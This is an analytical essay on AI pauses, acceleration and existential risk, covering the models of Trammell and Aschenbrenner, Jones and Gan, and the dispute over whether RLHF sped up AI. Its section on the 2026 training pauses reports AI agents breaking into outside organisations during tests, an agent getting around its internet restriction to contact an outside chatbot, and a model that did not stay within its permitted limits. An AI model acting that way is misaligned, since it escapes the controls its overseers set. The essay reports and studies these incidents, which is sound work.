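A pause is worthwhile if people use it well enough. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how well that is. Suppose safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard rate of everything that comes later, and that development resumes unchanged after a short pause. Then, per month of pause,

risk saved = (share of later risk that a month's research removes) × (risk still ahead) − (hazard rate while waiting)

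Gan applies this to the risk of losing control of AI during an 18-month run-up to systems that outperform top experts. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. When the model is fitted to those judgments, a month of research removes about 8 percent of later risk, and a one-month pause at the start lowers cumulative risk by 0.117. After month 15.9, a pause raises cumulative risk, because the existing system is already dangerous and less risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

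A safe superintelligence would not pose that danger, but the same calculation applies to other dangers. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year, and a 65 percent chance of survival implies a cumulative future hazard of 0.43. One year at today's rate is 0.23 percent of that total, so a year's pause would lower total risk if people used it to remove more than 0.23 percent of the later hazard.

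This is harder than it sounds, because the protection has to last. Much of the risk in the simulation lies centuries ahead, so a better vaccine factory that closes after 30 years would barely reduce the total. A treaty or a scientific discovery might last longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model leaves out this benefit because it assumes the hazard rate cannot fall while technology stands still. Supporters and opponents of slowing down disagree about whether it could, and this is one of their main disagreements.

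### Experiments that carry their own risk

Speed affects transition risk differently. Suppose civilization will run 1,000 dangerous experiments, each with a 0.1 percent chance of ending it. The chance that civilization ends is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent, whether people run the experiments over ten years or a thousand. If haste doubles the risk of each experiment, the chance rises to 86 percent. If people run only 500 experiments at the original risk, it falls to 39 percent.

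The economist Charles Jones built a "Russian roulette" model of this kind in 2016. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each proportional advance in technology brings the same risk however quickly it happens. Speed therefore doesn't affect total risk, but stopping lowers it by avoiding all later experiments. With γ above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops technological growth.

A reader used a similar intuition against an early draft of Aschenbrenner's work, commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 post announcing the draft, that the hazard rate should fall close to zero if growth stopped. That would be right if all risk were transition risk, but nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to modify viruses would remain.

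Both kinds of risk probably exist. If haste makes experiments more dangerous, faster progress lowers the total state risk but raises the risk from experiments. In the next table, people have 1,000 experiments to run. The world carries a state risk of 0.1 percent a year until they finish, and then it is safe. At ten experiments a year, each experiment has a 0.1 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and this chance is proportional to the pace.

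| Experiments per year | Years needed | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 3 | 333 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 53% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 13% |

The safest pace is about three experiments a year. Going slower exposes people to existing dangers (state risk) for too long, and going faster makes them careless. Without state risk, slower would always be safer, and the reverse would be true if haste didn't make people careless.

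Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years the transition takes, so total transition risk stays the same. If ζ is less than 1, acceleration lowers the total. If ζ is more than 1, the hazard rate is convex in speed, so acceleration raises the total. The table uses a ζ of 2.

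Safety policy can change this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once people have started making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration can lower transition risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1, because higher yearly risk makes them more careful. This result comes partly from assuming that one sacrifice protects against many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, since the same sensors can detect leaks from one laboratory or twenty, but not of protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. They say that the model is not a thorough study of the question.

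A superintelligence could also change the risk of each experiment. If it caught half of the mistakes that human scientists would have missed, that would cancel a doubling of this risk caused by haste. But it might also propose experiments that people would never have thought of, and in Jones's model each of these adds risk no matter how fast research moves. Two safe superintelligences that sped up research equally could therefore lead to very different levels of total risk.

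### What changed in the 2025 version

The 2024 paper concludes that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration itself adds risk. In the abstract of a new version from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the risk-minimizing growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below this rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk.

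The change is useful because it allows for the possibility that growth is too fast. According to a passage from the new version quoted in a business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises the hazard rate more than proportionally. If there is any state risk, though, the safest rate is still above zero. The table of experiments has both features.

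If the safest rate of growth is above zero, permanent stagnation is not the safest policy. That doesn't establish that today's growth is below the safest rate, let alone that growth ten times as fast would be. A superintelligence could take the world from below the safest rate to far above it in a few years. In the table, going from one experiment a year to three raises survival from 33 to 53 percent, but going from three to 20 lowers it to 13 percent.

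Some commentators have drawn stronger conclusions than the work supports. 2PM concludes that risk "is outrun", although the passage it quotes describes when faster progress makes things worse. *AI acceleration*, a post about the 2024 paper in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner studied technology as a whole, not AI alone. They write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is a large part of what makes the future safe in their model.

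### How much risk is worth taking

Minimizing risk is only one possible goal. In his 2024 paper "The AI Dilemma," Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept for faster growth. According to Faster, please!, he concludes that most people should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk of extinction.

Suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, which is roughly the ratio Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today, and suppose γ is 2. Getting richer can then make life at most a quarter better, so even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most 20 percent. If γ is 3, the limit is 11 percent. No real technology offers infinite wealth, so the acceptable risk would be lower.

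Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the chance of dying early. A person who cared only about their own lifespan would accept up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death if survivors could expect to live twice as long. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept only a much smaller risk, since a catastrophe would take away those generations' lives too.

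Jones disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner less than it seems. Jones assumes that faster growth increases risk and asks how much added risk is acceptable, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster growth increases risk at all. Jones's dilemma applies in full when growth is above the safest rate, but it disappears below that rate, where faster growth lowers risk.

Other economists have modelled growth after an AI takeover. In their most favourable scenario, a system perfectly aligned with human flourishing runs a fully automated economy. They study the danger that the system's goals will conflict with human ones, so a good outcome in that scenario doesn't resolve the worry about a safe superintelligence.

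### Is this a time of perils?

In these models, long-term survival depends on the hazard rate falling. The astronomer Carl Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and others have suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will be followed by safety if humanity survives it. If they are wrong and the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year, civilization can expect to last about 1,000 more years. Removing all risk for a century would then add only 100 years.

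The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has defended the time of perils well. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best case for it. But he objects that the 2020 version of the model treated consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology. For example, people might consume more cautiously as they get richer but still invent new weapons.

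Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticizing an earlier draft and that the current model withstands the criticism. They have a point, since technology now raises the hazard rate directly, even if consumption stays the same. But the model still assumes that giving up enough consumption can offset the risk from any level of technology (the condition that β exceeds α), and Thorstad could reasonably ask for evidence of that too.

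Another objection, from a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that if the peak in risk is high enough, it might be better not to climb towards it. Suppose the world could either stay at a hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year or cross a peak with a cumulative hazard of 2 and then be safe forever. Crossing gives a 14 percent chance of lasting survival, while staying gives none. But staying gives a 90 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, and the odds become equal only after 20,000 years, so few people would choose to cross.

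They might not need to choose. The same commenter suggests flattening the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues. People could also wait at the low hazard rate, for thousands of years if necessary, until they knew how to cross the peak more safely. The case for hurrying is much stronger if the present hazard rate is high. At 1 percent a year, waiting a century would carry a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

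Carl Shulman raised a different problem in response to Aschenbrenner's post (leopold, 2019). He argued that rivalry between states drives dangerous spending more than people's level of consumption does. If so, greater wealth would pay for bigger arsenals as well as better vaccines, even in countries that care a lot about safety.

The 2024 paper doesn't model this rivalry, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner do say that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They cite later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that spending on existential safety is far from optimal even by ordinary economic standards. They add that slower technology would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. An arms race that went on for generations could be such a failure.

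Rivalry also makes it harder to slow down safely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down too and needs 12 months to catch up. But some rules that lower the leader's risk of an AI catastrophe raise the risk for the world. A monthly cap on risk, for example, slows the leader mostly late in development, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up while both are highly capable, which leaves the world with two dangerous programmes instead of one.

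## Whether work on AI safety is offset by the AI progress it enables

Safety research may affect more dangers than the one it targets, because faster progress can raise or lower total risk. Research that stops a superintelligence from pursuing its own aims also makes the system easier to sell and to trust with important work, so it may bring superintelligence sooner. The dangers of faster invention could then offset some of the reduction in misalignment risk.

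The *gain* is how much safety work would raise the chance of survival if nothing else changed. The *loss* is how much the AI progress that work enables lowers that chance. The offset is the loss divided by the gain. It is partial between 0 and 1 and full at 1. Above 1, the world would have been safer without the safety work. The offset can be negative if the extra progress lowers risk.

In an invented example, a superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe through misalignment, and all other dangers together carry an independent risk of 5 percent. The chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. If safety work cuts the misalignment risk to 2 percent and nothing else changes, the chance of survival rises to 93.1 percent, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. The table shows what happens if the same work also speeds up invention and so raises the risk from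 other dangers.

| Other risk after the safety work | Survival | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.1% | none |
| 8% | 90.2% | 39% |
| 12.8% | 85.5% | full |
| 15% | 83.3% | 129% |

Other risk has to rise to 1 − 0.855/0.98, or about 12.8 percent, to cancel the gain. That is more than two and a half times its starting level. When all the risks are small, the gain is fully offset if other risk rises by about as many percentage points as misalignment risk falls.

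### Which world would have come instead

This calculation assumes that without the safety work, somebody would have built the system prone to misalignment. If nobody would have built a superintelligence at all, only the 5 percent of other risk would remain, and the chance of survival would be 95 percent. The safe system still carries a 2 percent misalignment risk, so to match that chance of survival it has to cut other risk from 5 percent to about 3.1 percent (1 − 0.95/0.98), a reduction of nearly two fifths.

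Suppose other risk ends up at 8 percent. The chance of survival is then 90.2 percent, which is higher than with the unsafe system but lower than with no system. Whether the safety work made the world safer therefore depends on which of those two cases it is compared with.

Most people are unsure which of these worlds would have come about. If there was a 50 percent chance that somebody would have built the unsafe system anyway, and otherwise nobody would have built one, the break-even level of other risk is 7.9 percent. That level is 11.8 percent if the chance was 90 percent, and 4.0 percent if it was 10 percent.

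One reader of Nielsen's 2025 essay describes an unrestrained race between the United States and China, and among the companies within each. The reader considers alignment research the only organised attempt to make the result good for people. On this view, the chance that an unsafe system would be built even without safety work is close to 100 percent, so the work looks worthwhile even if it speeds up AI progress considerably. Nielsen thinks that alignment research helps drive the race and so causes part of the danger that the reader takes as given.

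### The dispute over human feedback

Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people are likely to rate highly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted it to be a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge.

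OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. According to Nielsen, earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media. He thinks ChatGPT's success helped start a race to superintelligence, and that RLHF, though meant to make AI safer, may therefore have raised existential risk.

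Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023. He thought it had added little to the earnings of AI companies, because they could get nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers. He also thought somebody else would have developed it once it became valuable. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. He expected most effective safety research to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he saw limited value in delaying AI before then. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

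A critic who replied to Christiano thought the effect was much larger. The critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that brought in about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good the underlying models had become.

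Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put world investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it, and Christiano was happy to accept that share. But Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that was sometimes aggressive towards users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that companies had no adequate substitute for RLHF. Others thought that Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not.

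The participants in the dispute did not settle whether another company would have developed RLHF just as soon, and they argued only about speed. Whether RLHF's safety benefit was offset also depends on how much it lowered the risk of misalignment and how much a few weeks of acceleration raised other risks. Nobody in the dispute estimated either amount.

Nielsen expects better alignment techniques to continue making each more powerful system acceptable to its customers while dangerous capabilities build up. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He advises leaving alignment mostly to the companies, since the market supplies it, and working outside them on governance and defence.

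This position contains a tension. If companies will always find people to do alignment work, one researcher who refuses hardly changes either the misalignment risk or the speed of AI progress. That is a good reason for the next researcher to choose something else. It is a weaker reason to think that the people already doing the work have made extinction more likely, since someone else would have done it in their place.

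### Measuring safety and capability together

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a way to check whether a safety method mainly advances AI in general, a side effect they call a "capabilities externality". Researchers should measure how much the method improves performance on a particular safety goal, and then its effect on general capability, for example through accuracy on a standard image-recognition test or scores in Atari games. A method improves the balance between safety and capability if it makes models safer than the usual progress in capability would have made them.

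Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models also tend to be better at this, so a method that raises both accuracy and detection may add nothing beyond what ordinary progress would bring. They show that detection can be improved without substantially raising accuracy.

Human feedback does worse on this test. When people rate summaries, answers and computer code, they prefer the work of smarter models, so training on those ratings can make a model more capable in general. Truthfulness has the same problem, since greater general knowledge alone can make a model more truthful. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working instead on honesty and on calibration, which means making a model's confidence match how often it is right.

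They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term dangers. They say that many useful safety problems can be studied with existing systems, and that plenty of other people are already making AI more capable. Christiano's view that most effective safety work will need systems close to being dangerous supports the argument they reject, although he could also wait for others to build those systems.

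The test is useful for comparing research projects, but it can miss the effect that worries Nielsen most. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting patients might leave every test score unchanged and still persuade hospitals to buy the chatbot. The extra revenue would pay for a more capable model. To detect this, researchers would also need to know how many customers bought the chatbot because of the filter.

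### When safer systems invite more risk

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring seat belts and other safety equipment had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. But in 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the American government had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

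AI developers compete to be first, and Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled this competition in 2022. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates the model with a hypothetical breakthrough that lets every company align most of its systems cheaply. The systems become safer at any given level of performance. But each company can now take more risk to improve performance and get ahead of its rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

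Oddly, the model implies that a small safety breakthrough may reduce risk more at companies that care little about safety than at companies that are somewhat careful. The less careful companies may already be pushing performance as far as is practical. If so, they cannot easily turn extra safety into more performance, and the breakthrough reduces risk. Somewhat careful companies still have room to push harder, which may cancel out the benefit of a small breakthrough, so only a large one is sure to help.

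In the invented example, suppose companies use up half of the improvement by deploying more powerful systems, so misalignment risk falls only from 10 to 6 percent. Other risk then needs to reach only 9 percent, instead of 12.8 percent, to cancel the remaining gain. If companies use up the whole improvement, misalignment risk stays at 10 percent, and the gain is fully offset even if other risk does not rise.

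How much of a safety improvement developers offset through further development depends on what that development is worth to them. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose development could trigger a disaster that ends the profits of both. Each firm immediately sees when the other stops. Broadly, the firms stop when the risk of developing a little longer outweighs the percentage rise in profits it would bring.

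Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of disaster starts near zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of development, and that the firms at first plan to stop after five years. Safety work then halves the yearly risk at every stage.

| How much another year of development raises profits | When the firms now stop | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the fifth year | After 5 years | 12% | 6% |
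| Less and less, in inverse proportion to the years already spent | After 7.1 years | 12% | 12% |
| Always by 5% | After 10 years | 12% | 22% |

In the middle row, the offset is exactly full because the firms keep developing until they have used up all the extra safety. In the last row, it is more than full because profits keep growing at the same rate and the firms continue to much more dangerous levels of development. Few products are likely to keep growing in value like this. Modeling Cooperation also considers a more than full offset highly unlikely in practice, since it requires restrictive assumptions in Trager's model too.

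The kind of safety work also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down AI development and speed it up again. Safety research and institutions advance at speed *g*, on a scale where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. There is no risk while the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, in the simplest version of the model, disaster occurs at a constant hazard rate λ.

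Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. A strategy is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by changing course alone. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these limits, firms may either race or keep pace with safety.

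If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard rate of 1.2 a year, two firms that start level with safety research can stay level with it and run no risk. Safety work that cuts the hazard rate to 0.4 makes them race, and the chance of disaster within five years is 86 percent. But if safety research also speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms keep pace with safety research again even at the lower hazard rate.

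Safety work can backfire if it only makes reckless development less dangerous. Work that helps safety keep up with capability encourages restraint. Real companies may respond less predictably because they don't know the hazard rate. They also can't fully see what their rivals are developing, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that more safety research by three competing companies only partly reduces the chance of catastrophe. In its illustrative baseline, each company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring each to devote 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent while they keep racing. A common limit on the computing power used for capability research would lower it to 4.1 percent. These figures cover only the loss of control over AI, not the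 weapons and other inventions that a safe system might bring.

Helping only the more careful developers is not a dependable solution. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rival, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more so. Laboratory evidence suggests that a developer's position in the race also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development over safe development. A technique that helps the leader pull ahead could therefore make its rivals less careful.

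### The training pauses of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but said a pause would be very hard to enforce. By the summer, safety problems were slowing OpenAI and Anthropic, although there was no agreement to pause.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

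On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

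These pauses are good evidence that concern about safety can slow AI development, even at companies in a race. But each company stopped only part of its work, and nobody required its rivals to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It also finds limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

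The pauses also fit Nielsen's argument, since better alignment would have removed a reason for delay. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market because it did not reliably do what it was supposed to. If alignment researchers had fixed this by October, OpenAI could have released it.

AI progress may partly make up for this by speeding up safety research. The reader who described the race without brakes guesses that people working without AI might need 20 or 50 years to solve alignment, while AI could do years of that work in weeks or months. But a system that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. How much it improves safety then depends on which work its owners give it, and a company under pressure from rivals has reason to choose the more profitable kind.

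### What a week is worth

People who argue about the offset often argue about weeks, as Christiano and his critic did. Converting weeks into risk requires an estimate of how much each week of acceleration lowers the chance of survival. In the invented example, safety work raises that chance by 7.6 points. Bringing superintelligence forward by four weeks would cancel the gain only if each week lowered the chance by at least 1.9 points. If the work brought it forward by 16 weeks, half a point per week would be enough.

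Nobody has measured how much of the benefit of AI safety work is offset by the AI progress it enables. Researchers can test a model's capabilities before and after they apply a safety method, but they can't observe what would have happened if nobody had invented the method. The race models use assumed hazard rates rather than rates estimated from data. A pause has a known length, but nobody knows how many dangerous inventions it delayed, or whether defenders used the time. All of these sources also cover misalignment more than the dangers that would remain if alignment succeeded.

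Whether acceleration makes the world less safe is itself disputed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year jump raised the chance of lasting survival by an average of slightly more than a thousandth of a percentage point per week. At that rate, 16 weeks of acceleration would make the world very slightly safer, adding to the benefit of safety work instead of offsetting it. But this estimate assumes that protection can advance along with everything else.
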